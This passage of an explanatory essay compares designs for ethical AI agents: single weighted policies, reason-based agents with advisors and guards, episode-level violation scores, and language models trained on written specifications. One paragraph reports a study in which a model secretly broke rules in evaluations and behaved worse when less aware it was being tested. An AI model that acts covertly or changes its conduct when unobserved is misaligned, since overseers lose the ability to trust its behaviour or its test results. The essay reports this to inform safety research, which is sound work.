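Both agents were brittle. The single-policy agent did worse at rescues and deliveries, but the reason-based agent pushed more than twice as many people. Explicit rules didn't help, because the failures were in the networks that carried them out.

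The reason-based agent was easier to repair because only some of its networks had to be replaced. For the single-policy agent, Dargasz had to recalculate the ethical weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2 after the first change and from 1.95 to 2.49 after the second, and then train a new policy for 30,000 episodes each time. Both new policies performed without a fault.

On a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four moving people, the reason-based agent delivered every parcel and made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with somebody in the water. It pushed 40 people, one for each conflict it detected. There is no single-policy result for this map because the algorithm hadn't found a weight after two hours. The algorithm also requires every action to have exactly one possible outcome, so Dargasz couldn't run the single-policy agent with random drowning. The comparison that would test the charge of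 overfitting is therefore missing. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues have since extended the approach to several moral values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026).

These limits apply to computing an exact weight, not to training single policies. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained many such policies in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, for a billion steps each. One run took about three hours on a single processor. The agents could benefit from unethical acts, such as killing harmless animals for food.

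Singh and colleagues found a different fault in weighted sums. An agent that commits one violation in every episode and an agent that commits ten in every tenth episode have the same average, so a fixed weight can't tell them apart. Their alternative scores each episode as a whole. With *G* for the game score, *v* for the number of violations and *k* for the number tolerated, the score in its basic form is

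$$\sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,G - v$$

where σ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. If *k* is 1, an episode with one violation keeps 99.8% of its game score, and an episode with two keeps 0.2%.

At similar average game scores, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.04 violations with this method, 2.20 with fixed weights, and 1.14 with a third method, which adjusts the weight during training to keep average violations within the limit. A single policy can come close to respecting a limit that anyone can read in the formula, which weakens the claim that merging leaves nothing to contest. But it still doesn't guarantee that any particular episode will stay within the limit. Singh and colleagues object that shielding leaves safety "in the machinery rather than the agent", and agents that fail once their filter is off support their objection.

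### Who may act as advisor

Dargasz calls the reason-based agent's actions justifiable on the assumption that its reasoning is sound, and that soundness comes from the advisor. The design relies on the advisor as a moral authority instead of choosing a moral theory, so whether the agent's actions are justifiable depends largely on who the advisor is.

Jahn and colleagues allow for an overseer, an expert committee, a user, a set of norms that emerged from public deliberation, or a mixture of these. Dargasz argues that no individual or group should simply impose its convictions on everybody else. But relying on public opinion may implicitly commit the designers to the view that whatever most people approve of is right. As partial solutions, Dargasz suggests involving ethicists in the feedback, starting the agent with a few rules that most moral theories support, and drawing on social choice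 theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences.

Whoever picks the weights for a single policy has the same legitimacy problem, though it is usually less visible. Readable rules let outsiders see what the advisor has taught, but don't let them change it. In GRACE the advisor has the final say, so a patient who objects to the therapy assistant's risk rule can name the rule but can't alter it unless some institution hears the complaint. If the patient were the advisor, they could delete the rule's protection, while the company in that role could rank its own interests first. A procedure for contesting the rules has to come from outside the architecture.

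### Models trained on a written specification

A language model can be another kind of single policy, with its norms written in ordinary prose. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the improved versions. A second stage uses the model's comparisons between answers as a reward. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* has a model reason with a specification in its context, keeps the examples that follow the specification well, and trains on them with the specification removed. The model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason from them before it answers.

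Training a model on a written specification avoids part of the argument against single policies. The public can read and criticise the specification, which can express exceptions and degrees that two labels can't. Jahn and colleagues consider Constitutional AI promising, but object that it relies on opaque neural reasoning without a transparent justification. The objection still applies when the model writes out its reasoning, because its action may not follow from what it wrote. Amending the specification also has no effect until somebody retrains the model.

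The results of deliberative alignment are better than the charge of brittleness suggests. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues tested it using a specification that forbids covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Across 26 evaluations unlike the training material, OpenAI o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may be due to the model recognising that it was being tested, because it behaved worse when it was less aware of this. A rate of 0.4% may be tolerable for a chatbot, but an agent that takes thousands of consequential actions a day would still break the rules regularly, and a filter could stop some of those violations.

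Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, provides evidence for combining the approaches. Jahn and colleagues report that it predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases, and that adding symbolic moral reasoning made it more consistent and harder to mislead. GRACE's learned layer could itself be a model trained on a specification, which would leave fewer bad proposals for the Guard to catch. Jahn and colleagues plan to evaluate GRACE by measuring how much the moral guidance reduces task performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether it can learn from real human overseers.
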